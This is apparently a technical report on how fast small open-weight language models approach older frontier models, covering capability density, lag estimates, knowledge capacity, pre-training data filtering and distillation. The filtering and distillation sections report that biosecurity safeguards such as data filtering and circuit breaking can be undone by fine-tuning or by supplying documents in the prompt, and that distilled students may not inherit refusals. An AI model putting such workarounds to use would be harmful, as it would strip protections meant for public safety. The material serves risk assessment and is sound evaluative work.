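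Researchers measure this change in two ways. Capability density tracks how many parameters it takes to reach a given score. Lag is the number of months between a frontier model and a small model reaching the same score. Lag is usually more helpful for a release decision, because it links the small model to a particular frontier model whose dangers someone may already have assessed.

### How capability density works

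Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, define a model's density as

ρ = N̂ / N

N is the model's actual number of parameters. N̂ is its effective parameter size, the number of parameters a model from a fixed reference family would need to reach the same score. A model with a density (N̂/N) of 2 performs like a reference model twice its size.

Finding N̂ requires a curve that links parameters to scores. The researchers could not fit one directly, because the reference models they trained had only 5 million to 828 million parameters and mostly did no better than guessing on the tests. They therefore worked through loss, which falls steadily with size even in models too weak to answer the questions. They first fitted

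L = a·N^(−α) + b·D^(−β)

This resembles the formula from Hoffmann and colleagues, and D is again the number of training tokens, but here L covers only the answer, including its reasoning steps. L is low when the model assigns a high probability to the correct worked solution.

The next step links loss to the test score S:

S = c / (1 + e^(−γ(L − l))) + d

This S-shaped curve is flat near the guessing rate when loss is high, flat near the maximum score when loss is low, and steep in between. The constant l is the loss at the middle of the curve. Xiao and colleagues fitted this step to larger, well-trained models from the MiniCPM-3 family. They found that the curve accurately predicted the scores of two models with tens of billions of parameters that they had held back from the fit.

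To find a new model's effective size, they run both steps backwards. The score gives an equivalent loss, and the loss gives a number of parameters:

L̂ = l − (1/γ)·ln(c/(S − d) − 1)

N̂ = ((L̂ − b·D₀^(−β)) / a)^(−1/α)

D₀ is fixed at 1 trillion tokens, so N̂ is the size of a reference model trained on that much text.

The last formula becomes unstable for very good models. As L̂ approaches b·D₀^(−β), the lowest loss that any reference model could reach on a trillion tokens, N̂ grows without limit. If α were one-third, halving the gap between the two losses would multiply the effective size by eight. A small gain in score, perhaps from test questions in the training data, can then look like a large gain in density. The estimates also extend far beyond the sizes of the reference models. A 9-billion-parameter model with a density of 3 has an effective size of 27 billion, more than 30 times the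 largest model used in the first step.

Xiao and colleagues applied the method to 29 open models released since Llama 1 in February 2023, using five tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. Llama 1 had a density below 0.1, while Gemma 2 9B and MiniCPM-3-4B, both from 2024, reached about 3. The highest density at each date followed

ln(ρ_max) = A·t + B

where t is the number of days since Llama 1 came out. A straight line on a logarithmic scale means steady doubling, with a doubling time of ln 2 / A. With A at about 0.007, density doubled roughly every 3.3 months. The team called this the Densing Law. The version published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025 covers 51 models released up to April 2025 and gives 3.5 months, according to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*.

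The law describes an observed trend, and Xiao and colleagues warn that a different choice of tests or reference models would change the rate. Even on a single test, MMLU, they found a doubling time of about 144 days before the release of ChatGPT and 95 days afterwards.

### Trying the law on real models

Suppose a model with 70 billion parameters sets the reference score today. If density doubles every 3.5 months, it rises by a factor of 2^(12/3.5), or about 10.8, in a year. A model with 6.5 billion parameters should then reach the same score. After two years the factor is about 116, and 0.6 billion parameters should be enough.

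Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in July 2023, is one test of the one-year figure. It scores 113.1 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. Mistral 7B came within two points of that ten weeks later, and Gemma 2 9B reached 119.5 after eleven months. If anything, smaller models caught up faster than predicted. But the law concerns the densest models of each date, and Llama 2 70B may not have been one of them, in which case smaller models would overtake it sooner.

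The two-year figure is harder to check because Epoch AI's data on small models includes none below 4 billion parameters, but the same rate can be tested on a larger starting model. Qwen2.5 32B, released in September 2024, scored 47% on GPQA Diamond and 70% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. At that rate, a model of about 4 billion parameters should have matched it by August 2025. Tencent released Hunyuan 4B that month, and it scored 61% on GPQA Diamond but only 52% on MMLU-Pro.

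The small model therefore beat the prediction by 14 points on one test and fell 18 short of it on the other. Epoch AI combines results from several testers, which may explain part of the difference. Another likely reason is that the tests rely on stored facts to different degrees, and factual recall does not follow the law, as the next section explains. A 0.6-billion-parameter model might match a 70-billion-parameter one from two years earlier at some kinds of reasoning, but probably not at everything.

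### Why small models keep improving

Xiao and colleagues attribute most of the rise in density to larger and better training sets. Meta trained Llama 1 on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion, after careful cleaning. The increase is even clearer per parameter. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so Epoch AI's compute estimates imply that Llama 2 70B was trained on about 28 tokens per parameter and Gemma 2 9B on almost 900. This extra training raises measured density because the reference models are trained on a fixed one trillion tokens.

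Reinforcement learning has added a further gain. The developer has the model attempt problems, such as mathematics questions with known answers, and adjusts it to make successful approaches more likely. Alibaba's QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from March 2025, has the same number of parameters as Qwen2.5 32B but scored 59% on GPQA Diamond, compared with 47% for Qwen2.5 32B. On the Intelligence Index, a combined score from the testing company Artificial Analysis, QwQ-32B scored 48 and Qwen2.5 32B scored 26. Xiao and colleagues measured only base models, which have had only pre-training, so their doubling time leaves out most of this improvement.

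Distillation from stronger models, covered in a later section, also helps. Better graphics cards also raise the limit on what counts as small. Epoch AI put the limit at about 28 billion parameters for Nvidia's RTX 4090 and 40 billion for its successor, the RTX 5090.

### Checking the trend against costs

If reaching a given score takes fewer parameters each year, it should also get cheaper. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) collected model prices from April 2024 to October 2025 and multiplied them by the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark. Among the models that offered the best value, the price of reaching a fixed score fell by a factor of five to ten per year.

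Part of that fall came from competition and cheaper hardware. To exclude these effects, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open models, which many companies can offer at close to cost, and subtracted the decline in hardware prices. That left an improvement of about threefold per year, which halves the cost every seven or eight months. Density doubles about twice as fast, probably partly because newer models write much longer reasoning, so the number of parameters needed to reach a given score falls faster than the total computation.

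The price data are also a reason not to use a single rate for everything. On GPQA Diamond, prices fell 31-fold per year for the highest-scoring group of models and 1.7-fold for the lowest.

The models can also be compared by training compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train GPT-4. Gemma 2 9B, released a year after GPT-4's June 2023 version, came within about two points of that version on the Capabilities Index with 4.3 × 10^23 FLOP, almost 50 times less. This pair is a favourable example, but estimates across many models of how quickly the compute needed for a given capability falls range from a factor of two to several hundred per year, partly because one model that used unusually little or much compute can set the trend for its group.

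These estimates differ on the rate, but all of them show that the size or cost of a model with a given ability is falling. A legal limit set at a fixed parameter count would therefore miss more and more of the models it was meant to cover. The estimates are too rough to predict when models of a particular size will become dangerous.

### Measuring lag

In August 2025, Epoch AI measured how far small open models lag behind the best models of any kind. It first worked out the largest model that would fit on one gaming graphics card, allowing about half a byte per parameter plus room for the KV cache and other software. It then drew one trend line through the scores of the best open models within that limit at each date, and another through the scores of the best models of any kind. The lag was the average distance between the two lines.

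The lag was 7.4 months on GPQA Diamond, 7.3 on MMLU-Pro, 6.3 on the Artificial Analysis index and 12.4 on LM Arena, a site where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Epoch AI summarised the lag as six to twelve months.

Microsoft's Phi 3 Medium, with 14 billion parameters, scored 33% on GPQA Diamond in April 2024, compared with 31% for the version of GPT-4 released ten months earlier. But GPQA Diamond is a multiple-choice test on which guessing earns about 25%, so neither model did much better than chance. LM Arena voters also rated Phi 3 Medium well below GPT-4, with a score of 1,201 against GPT-4's 1,275. Google's Gemma 2 27B, which came twelve months after that version of GPT-4, is a more convincing match because it scored higher than GPT-4 on both measures, with 36% on GPQA Diamond and 1,286 on LM Arena.

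A later pair of models is even closer. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 60% on GPQA Diamond and 77% on MMLU-Pro, and Qwen3 14B matched both scores six months later.

For gpt-oss-20b, released in August 2025, Epoch AI's data give four different lags:

| Measure | gpt-oss-20b | First frontier model to score as high | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 62% | o1-mini at high effort, September 2024 | 11 months |
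| MMLU-Pro | 74% | GPT-4o, May 2024 | 15 months |
| Artificial Analysis index (2025 version) | 49 | o1, December 2024 | 8 months |
| LM Arena | 1,330 | GPT-4o, May 2024 | 15 months |

These lags are longer than Epoch AI's averages because gpt-oss-20b was not the best small model of its time. LG's EXAONE 4.0 32B, released three weeks earlier, scored 74% on GPQA Diamond and 82% on MMLU-Pro. The lags also depend on whose test results are used. OpenAI's own GPQA Diamond score for gpt-oss-20b was 71.5%, which would make o1 the first frontier model to do as well and shorten the lag on that test from 11 months to 8.

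### Open models of any size

People often quote a shorter lag that applies to a different group of models. In May 2026, Epoch AI compared the best closed models with the best open-weight models of any size. For each day since January, it found the last date on which no closed model was significantly better than that day's leading open model. The gap averaged four months, or six if the open model's estimated score had to exceed that of the closed model it was catching up with.

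Most of the leading open models in that comparison are far too large for a gaming card. The trillion-parameter Kimi K2.5, which led the open models in late January 2026, scores 148.2 on the Capabilities Index. GPT-5 had passed that score less than six months earlier. Qwen 3.5 Flash, Alibaba's hosted version of a 35-billion-parameter model, came out in February and scores 144.9. OpenAI's o3 had passed that score by April 2025, ten months earlier. On the central estimate, the small model was therefore well over four months behind, although the uncertainty is large, with a range of about 141 to 151 for the Qwen model.

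A developer who applies the four-month figure to a small model will therefore tend to overstate its ability. Applying Epoch AI's small-model figure to a trillion-parameter model would tend to understate its ability, which is worse for safety.

### Small models in 2026

Qwen3.5-27B scored 84.2% on GPQA Diamond in February 2026, according to Design for Online's *Qwen*, about the same as Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro eleven months earlier. By then, though, the test had become too easy to separate the best models, and Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped it from its index in September because so many models scored near the top.

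The index itself is a better guide if both scores come from the same version. HyperAI Super Neural's *Open-Source Small LLMs Reach GPT‑5‑Level Intelligence* describes an April 2026 comparison in which Qwen3.5-27B scored 42, level with GPT-5 at its medium reasoning setting. Gemma 4 31B scored 39, close to GPT-5 at its low setting. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so the small models were six to eight months behind a frontier model that was not using its full reasoning effort.

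The jump in August was much larger. Qwen 3.8 27B scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, one point behind two far larger models, GLM-5.2 and the 1.7-trillion-parameter DeepSeek V4 Pro (Willison, 2026). The highest score that month was 63, for Claude Opus 5 (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

The index has since changed so much that the same models now have very different scores:

| Model | Released | Total parameters | Index, August 2026 | Index, November 2026 |
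|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | April 2026 | 31 billion | 30 | — |
| Muse Glimmer | August 2026 | 30 billion | 35 | 6 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | August 2026 | 27 billion | 52 | 20 |
| Inkling 2 Mini | November 2026 | 26.4 billion | — | 20 |

Index scores from August and November cannot be meaningfully compared, because Artificial Analysis introduced version 5 of the index in late October. The new version uses harder tasks and counts long ones more heavily. Muse Glimmer's weights did not change between August and November. Gemma 4 31B had also lost nine points between April and August under an earlier revision.

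Qwen3.8 27B scored 22 points above the slightly larger Gemma 4 31B in August. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B* gives open models with 4 to 40 billion parameters a median score of only 11 on the new index, so the leaders are well ahead of a typical small model.

A model can also match an older frontier model on average but be worse at the long tasks that matter for some kinds of misuse. In August, Artificial Analysis' *Muse Glimmer* (2026) put the model one point behind Kimi K2.5, which has 33 times as many parameters. On realistic office tasks, however, Muse Glimmer was rated at 953, compared with 1,004 for Kimi K2.5 and 1,141 for Qwen3.6 27B.

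### Public tests and private tests

Nearly all of these lags come from tests with public questions. Developers may train on the questions by accident, or keep adjusting a model until its scores on well-known tests go up. Epoch AI warns that small open models are especially likely to have been tuned this way, and that their lag in real use may be somewhat longer.

The best evidence on the size of the effect comes from open models of all sizes. *How far behind are open models?*, a 2026 analysis by the team behind the WeirdML programming benchmark, covers nine public tests and eight private ones. The team set score thresholds on each test, usually five percentage points apart, and measured the time between the first closed model crossing each threshold and the first open model crossing it. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds in September 2024, and DeepSeek R1 crossed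 them 4.3 months later.

On public tests, open models were four to six months behind. On private tests, they were eight to ten months behind.

Some of this difference may not be real. People who run private tests often use outside companies to host open models, and a faulty setup can lower a model's scores. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems in FrontierMath, one of the private tests, which could have helped its closed models. However, the team suspects that the gap in real work is even larger, because developers train on the kinds of task that are easy to turn into tests.

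Nobody has repeated the analysis for small models alone. If their lag also nearly doubled on private tests, the seven months that Epoch AI found on GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro would become a little over a year. That is a guess, but a reasonable one to plan with until someone measures the lag.

Muse Glimmer's fall from 35 to 6 is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it. Version 5 is the first version of the index to use mostly private data, and Artificial Analysis' current page on *Muse Glimmer* places the model below the median for its size, though it was among the stronger models in its class in August. But the new tests are also harder and include more office work, which was already a weakness of the model, and newer competitors have raised the median. Raschka observed in *Muse Glimmer 30B Architecture Notes* that the model was mostly ahead of Qwen3.6 27B in Meta's results,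 on tests Meta chose, but slightly behind it on the independent index.

Poor results on private tests are a reason to doubt that a small model has caught up with earlier frontier models, but they do not show that it is safe. A model tuned to public programming tests may still have become better at programming.

### Reporting the comparison

A claim that a small model "matches last year's frontier" should name the frontier model and its release date, the test and its version, and who ran the test. Raschka's online gallery of models is a good example of how to handle versions. It lists scores from the old and new versions of the Artificial Analysis index separately and leaves a gap where a model has no new score.

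The report should also include the settings used. Qwen3.8 27B scored 52 only at its highest reasoning effort. Qubrid, a company that sells access to AI models, lists scores of 44 at medium effort and 35 with reasoning turned off. A developer who compares a small model at full effort with a frontier model at low effort should say so, and also say whether the small model was quantized.

Reporting a range of lags is more honest than reporting only the most flattering one. The range should include a lag measured on at least one private test and, if one exists, on a test close to the harm in question. General scores are a reason to look up what the earlier frontier model could do in biology or cybersecurity, but they cannot replace testing the small model in those fields.

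The developer of gpt-oss-20b could fairly say that in August 2025 the model's scores on four general measures, mostly from outside tests, matched those that frontier models had first reached 8 to 15 months earlier. The developer would also need to say that the lag was probably longer on private tests and that none of the four measures directly tested dangerous abilities.

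## Separating what the model knows from what it can work out

Small models have caught up with older frontier models mainly at reasoning, and they still know far fewer facts. OpenAI's two open models make the difference easy to see, because the company trained them in much the same way and gave them the same tests at high reasoning effort:

| Test | gpt-oss-20b | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics, no tools) | 91.7% | 92.5% |
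| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 60.7% | 62.4% |
| GPQA Diamond (hard science questions, no tools) | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 42.5% | 57.6% |
| MMMLU in Swahili (academic questions) | 60.7% | 72.3% |

The larger model is barely ahead on mathematics and software repair, where the problem itself contains most of what a solver needs. It leads by about 15 points on the medical conversations in HealthBench, though missing facts may not explain that whole gap because HealthBench also rewards good communication. On academic questions, it leads by about 12 points in Swahili but by under five in Spanish, which has far more text online.

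OpenAI also tested recall directly. On SimpleQA, a deliberately hard set of short factual questions, gpt-oss-20b answered 6.7% of questions correctly and 91.4% incorrectly, leaving very few unanswered. On PersonQA, which covers public facts about people, it answered 15.5% correctly and 53.2% incorrectly.

### Why facts take up room

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) invented up to 20 million people and gave each one a random date of birth from 67,200 possibilities (12 months, 28 days and 200 years). Specifying one of those dates takes log₂ 67,200, or about 16 bits, even for someone who already knows a million other people's birthdays.

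Addition is different from recalling a random date, which a model can only memorise, because one short procedure covers every possible sum. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) point out in *How much do language models memorize?* that a model can correctly add two numbers without having seen that sum. Better training can therefore improve a model's reasoning without adding parameters, by replacing many memorised cases with a method that handles them all.

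Most real facts fall between those a model can only know from its training data and those it can work out. A model that has never read about a certain composer from Osaka can guess the composer's nationality but not the year of birth.

### How many facts fit

Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on short biographies of their invented people. From the accuracy of each model's recall, they calculated the minimum number of bits it must have stored. Models of many sizes and designs levelled off at about 2 bits per parameter. For a model with 20 billion parameters, that gives

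20 billion × 2 bits = 40 billion bits = 5 GB

of facts. A trillion-parameter model would have room for 250 GB.

The 2-bit figure assumes nearly ideal conditions, in which each fact appears about 1,000 times during training. With 100 exposures, capacity fell to 1 bit per parameter, or 2.5 GB for the same model. At 100 exposures, capacity for useful facts fell 20-fold when useless text outnumbered useful text seven to one. Labeling the useful text, much like putting "wikipedia.org" in front of it, cut the loss to twofold.

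A model's design and storage format also affect how much knowledge it can hold. A mixture of experts with 32 experts stored 1.3 times less knowledge than a dense model of the same total size, even though it used only 8.8% of its parameters at a time. Rounding the parameters to 8 bits did not reduce capacity, but rounding them to 4 bits after training reduced it to 0.7 bits per parameter. A 4-bit copy made for home use might therefore lose rare facts while reasoning about as well as the original. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-20b with this rounding in place, so that model may have lost less.

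Morris and colleagues reached a higher figure, about 3.6 bits per parameter, by training models on random strings. These strings contain no pattern to learn, so a trained model can help compress them only to the extent that it has memorised them. At that rate, 20 billion parameters would hold 9 GB. However, the models had at most 7 million parameters, and a random string is not a fact that anyone can ask about. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) describes a similar experiment that gave only 0.78 bits per parameter, or about 2 GB for a 20-billion-parameter model. That figure is the amount the models stored, which may be less than they could have stored.

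The estimates differ more than fourfold, so 5 GB is only a rough guide. But a parameter stored in 4 bits cannot hold more than 4 bits of information, so 20 billion of them cannot hold more than 10 GB, however good the training.

Even 5 GB can hold a great many facts. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and English textbooks together contain less than 14 billion bits of knowledge, which is under 2 GB. Small size therefore limits how many subjects a model can know well more than it limits how well the model can know any one of them. Someone could in principle train a small model on much of the published literature in a single field.

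### Whether newer small models know more

If better training cannot compress facts, a small model from 2026 should recall about as many rare facts as one of the same size from 2023. In April 2026, Bojie Li (not Allen-Zhu's co-author), chief scientist of the start-up Pine AI, published a test of this idea called Incompressible Knowledge Probes. It has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of 200.

Six models of increasing strength define the tiers. A question belongs in the third tier, for example, if Qwen3 32B answered it correctly and Qwen2.5 7B did not. The lowest tier includes the question of what the capital of Norway is. The seventh contains questions that none of the six models could answer, such as which body of water the Bolshaya Khopa in northern Russia flows into.

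Li later revised the work in response to criticism. The revised version covers 93 open models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters, and their scores lie close to a line:

accuracy = 0.242 + 0.159 × log₁₀(parameters in billions)

Every tenfold increase in size adds about 16 percentage points of accuracy. The fitted line gives an accuracy of about 45% for a model with 20 billion parameters and 72% for one with a trillion. Size accounts for 91% of the variation in accuracy between models.

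Among mixture-of-experts models, total parameters account for 67% of the variation in recall and active parameters for 41%. So gpt-oss-20b's recall should be closer to that of a model with 21 billion parameters than to that of one with 3.6 billion.

Li then added release dates to the calculation. Doubling a model's effective size should raise its accuracy by about 0.149 × log₁₀ 2, or 4.5 percentage points. If density doubled every 3.5 months, the rate given by the Densing Law, models of a fixed size should gain about 1.3 points a month. The measured gain was 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

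At a fixed size, open models have improved much faster on reasoning-heavy tests than on SimpleQA, which tests factual recall. They gained about 2 points a month on GPQA Diamond and 0.8 on MMLU-Pro, compared with 0.03 on SimpleQA, though Li had SimpleQA scores for only ten models. Hunyuan 4B fits this pattern, since it beat the Densing Law's prediction on GPQA Diamond but fell short of it on MMLU-Pro.

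### Errors in the test

Li's April version drew attention mostly for its estimates of closed models' sizes, including 9.7 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5. In *Sanity-checking "Incompressible Knowledge Probes"* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, two writers using the names Benjamin and Lawrence reran the analysis and found two serious problems.

One problem was in the scoring. Each wrong answer subtracted a point, so a model that guessed a lot could score below zero on a tier. According to the paper, these negative scores were kept, but the code raised them to zero. This helped small models most, raising the average for those with under a billion parameters from about −0.39 to 0.05. Because small models scored too well, each extra point of accuracy seemed to require a much larger increase in size, and the size estimates for the best closed models became enormous.

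Benjamin and Lawrence also flagged 131 of the 1,400 questions as ambiguous or wrong, including a quarter of those about computer scientists, many of whom share a name with another researcher. After they corrected both problems, the estimate for GPT-5.5 fell to about 1.5 trillion parameters. They took this as a sign that the method was unreliable, not as the model's true size.

The April version had estimated the trend over time at −0.0010 a month, against a predicted gain of 0.0117. Benjamin and Lawrence still found a flat trend when they recalculated it with adjustments for developer and model family, with and without the scoring error. Their figures were all within 0.004 of zero. They also agreed that total parameters predict recall better than active ones, but thought the advantage looked exaggerated because most of the active counts fell within a narrow range.

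Li replied that AI agents had produced the paper, code and data in about four days, and that publishing it had been premature. In the revised version, wrong answers score zero instead of losing points. Li also removed 89 questions and now gives parameter ranges for closed models, such as 1.5 to 15 trillion for GPT-5.5. A drawback of the new scoring is that a model that could answer correctly but refuses gets the same zero as one that lacks the knowledge.

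The flat trend is the most important result for small models, and it looks solid for the kind of fact tested. But the hardest questions are all about obscure researchers, places, institutions and works. A developer who concentrates the training data on science could improve a model's recall of rare biology without changing its score on questions about Russian rivers. Li's result is therefore good evidence that small models are not catching up in general knowledge, but much weaker evidence about what they know in any one dangerous field.

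### Which harms depend on rare facts

How much each kind of misuse relies on stored facts is still mostly a matter of argument, supported by indirect measurements.

Troubleshooting a biology experiment probably takes both facts and reasoning. The troubleshooter has to recall how a procedure normally behaves, including details that appear in only a few papers, and then work out which step went wrong. The filtering experiments below provide some measurement of the recall part, since models trained without certain biology texts do much worse on questions about that material. But these are written questions, and answering them is not the same as fixing a failed experiment.

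Finding flaws in software probably depends less on rare facts. The attacker can give the model the code, and common types of flaw appear so often in public writing that even a small model is likely to have learned them. The two gpt-oss models' nearly equal scores on SWE-bench Verified are consistent with this, though that benchmark measures skill at repairing software rather than attacking it. However, an attack on an obscure industrial controller might require a manual that wasn't in the model's training data.

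Persuasion may depend less on rare facts than any other capability does. A persuasive message needs fluent language and a sense of what the reader cares about, and the user can supply details about the reader. A manipulator may not mind if the model invents its evidence. This argument is not an empirical finding, and it would not hold for readers who check what they are told.

The three also differ in how quickly a user discovers a mistake, which matters because gpt-oss-20b makes so many. An attacker can run attack code and see within seconds that it doesn't work. A beginner who follows a wrong laboratory instruction may lose weeks and still not know which step was wrong. A small model's lack of knowledge is therefore probably a better safeguard in biology than in cybersecurity, unless the user can make up for it in some other way.

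### Giving the model the missing facts

The main reply is that users can easily make up for what the model doesn't know. Software can search the internet or the user's own disk for relevant passages and add them to the prompt before the model answers. English Wikipedia had about 4.5 billion words in early 2024, which is less than 30 GB of plain text and fits on an ordinary laptop. The lookup tables described earlier also hold information outside the main network, but a developer has to train them into the model, whereas anyone can add a folder of documents.

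OpenAI trained gpt-oss-20b to search the web and open pages to make its answers more accurate and to reach information from after June 2024, when its training data ends. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard set of expert questions, tools raised the model's score from 10.9% to 17.3%. That put it ahead of gpt-oss-120b without tools, which scored 14.9%. On GPQA Diamond, tools raised it from 71.5% to 74.2%, still well below the larger model's 80.1%.

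The models could also run Python code, and OpenAI doesn't report how much of the gain came from searching. Even so, tools closed the whole gap with the larger model on one test and about a third of it on the other, so a score from memory alone can understate what a small model can do.

### Models that never learned the material

In a more controlled experiment, *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. They trained one on the full data and others on data without documents related to biological threats.

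The strictest filter removed any document that contained at least two terms from a list of key terms, which was about 8% of the pre-training documents. A milder version passed some of the flagged documents to a small classifier, a model trained to recognise risky text, and kept those it classified as harmless. Filtering used less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

O'Brien and colleagues measured the effect with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on harmless facts closely related to dangerous ones. Always picking the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. They therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone, and also ran a version in which the model judged each choice separately. On this harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects, common sense and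 reading comprehension showed no clear decline.

The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on 305 million tokens of the missing kind of text, which took about 17 hours on two high-end processors. The models still resisted this retraining after 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text, which quickly wore away one of those other safeguards, did not restore the knowledge either.

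Supplying the information in the prompt worked much better. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert but trivial for one who had the abstract. With the abstract in the prompt, both the filtered models and the unfiltered one did well.

Circuit breaking trains a model so that text on the forbidden subject disrupts its internal processing. This made the models less able to use the abstract, but none of the defences worked when the researchers fine-tuned a model and then gave it the abstract.

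This experiment tested the easiest form of retrieval, because the models received exactly the right passage. A real user has to find that passage and may need to combine several sources that disagree. The models were also fairly weak and could not search for themselves. The result shows that a model can use information it reads even if it didn't already know it, but it doesn't show that a small model can assemble a dangerous procedure from a large collection of documents.

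O'Brien and colleagues also question the threat itself, because a model may offer little uplift if a person could easily find the same information by searching. This objection is persuasive for a single fact, but less so for someone who doesn't know which question to ask, or who would need months to read and compare what a model can get through in an afternoon. How much the model helps such a person depends on its reasoning ability, which is where small models have been improving fastest.

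OpenAI filtered hazardous biosecurity material out of the training data for both gpt-oss models, reusing filters from GPT-4o. A developer who relies on such filtering should fine-tune the released model and then test it twice, once from memory and once with relevant documents supplied. The difference between the two scores indicates how much of the protection a user could undo with a search engine.

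### What documents leave out

Search can give a small model only what someone has written down and made accessible. Much laboratory skill has never been written down, such as knowing how a healthy cell culture looks on the third day or which shortcut in a published method ruins the result. Experienced people pass this on by working alongside others. Companies and governments also keep some of their methods secret.

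Larger models face much the same limit, because their training data also lacks most unpublished know-how. They may have an advantage with details that someone published, perhaps only once, in a thesis or an old forum post. A small model can find such a detail only if its search program covers that source and the model searches for it. A model that has learned many of these details can identify a relevant one without a search.

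Searching online also leaves a trace that running a model offline does not. The search company can log the queries, and websites can record visits. These records restore some of the visibility into how a model is used that a developer gives up by publishing the weights, but only until the user downloads the documents and works from a local copy.

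## Checking whether distillation carried over safety as well as capability

Much of a small model's reasoning ability may come from a larger model. In distillation, a developer trains a small student model on the outputs of a stronger teacher, and the student can become far better at mathematics or programming than its size would suggest. Distillation does not guarantee that the student will refuse dangerous requests, even if the teacher does.

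### How a student learns from a teacher

The simplest method is to collect the teacher's written answers and fine-tune the student on them. For a prompt x and a teacher's answer made up of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, training minimises

loss = −Σ ln q(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where q is the probability that the student gives to each token the teacher wrote. The developer needs only text, so the method works even on a closed model that customers reach over the internet. The student learns how the teacher behaved on the prompts in the data, and has to generalise from those to everything else.

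Matching token probabilities passes on more. Before writing each token, a teacher gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the student learns to reproduce the whole set. The usual measure of the mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(v) · ln(p(v) / q(v))

Here p(v) and q(v) are the teacher's and student's probabilities for token v, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. For example, if the teacher begins its reply to a borderline request with "Sorry" 60% of the time and "Sure" 40% of the time, and the student does so 10% and 90% of the time, the divergence is 0.6 × ln 6 + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.9), or about 0.75. It falls to zero when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. A single written answer would show the student only one of the two openings. But the developer needs the teacher's probabilities, which usually means having its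 weights, and the method is simplest when both models use the same vocabulary.

In on-policy distillation, the student generates text and the teacher supplies its own probabilities at each token. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, often by minimising KL(q ‖ p), which is KL(p ‖ q) with the two models swapped. This corrects mistakes the student itself makes and teaches it to recover from a bad start, which a collection of polished teacher answers rarely covers.

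All three methods depend on the prompts. If none of them calls for a refusal, the teacher has no occasion to demonstrate one.

### DeepSeek-R1 and its students

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, and six smaller models distilled from it. The smaller models showed how much reasoning ability a developer could transfer with written answers alone. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company trained each of them two or three times on the same 804,745 samples. These contained about 4.3 billion tokens, far fewer than the trillions used in pre-training. DeepSeek estimated that creating the samples cost about $10,000 in computing time.

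| Model | Starting model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.9% | 33.8% |
| 7 billion | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| 8 billion | Llama-3.1-8B | 50.4% | 49.0% |
| 14 billion | Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 59.1% |
| 32 billion | Qwen2.5-32B | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| 70 billion | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70.0% | 65.2% |
| R1 (teacher) | DeepSeek-V3-Base | 79.8% | 71.5% |

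GPT-4o scored 9.3% on the same mathematics problems and 49.9% on GPQA Diamond. The smallest student tripled GPT-4o's mathematics score but scored 16 points lower on the science questions, which rely more on stored knowledge.

DeepSeek also tested whether a small model could do as well without a teacher. It trained Qwen2.5-32B, the starting point for its 32-billion-parameter student, with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and science problems. That model scored 47.0% on AIME 2024 and 55.0% on GPQA Diamond, while the distilled model scored 72.6% and 62.1%. Earlier attempts on a 7-billion-parameter dense model and a 16-billion-parameter mixture of experts had produced no meaningful gain, because the models tended to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer.

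Other teams then applied reinforcement learning to DeepSeek's students. A survey of this work, *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), lists a 32-billion-parameter model, Skywork-OR1-32B-Preview, at 79.7% on AIME 2024, almost exactly R1's score. A 7-billion-parameter model from the same team rose from 55.5% to 69.8%. A teacher's score is therefore not an upper limit on what its student can do after more training.

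Smaller students seem to need more examples. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) reports results for Qwen2.5 models fine-tuned on s1K, a curated set of 1,000 problems with long worked solutions. The 32-billion-parameter version scored 60.1% on GPQA Diamond, about the same as the 59.6% the paper measured for DeepSeek's student of the same size. At 1.5 billion parameters, the s1K model scored 17.7% and DeepSeek's student 40.4%, although the two started from different versions of Qwen2.5. On AIME, even the large s1K model was far behind DeepSeek's. A developer with a capable starting model may therefore need very little teacher data to improve it on some tasks, and such a small dataset is easy to leave out of the model's documentation.

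### The apparent conflict with the Densing Law

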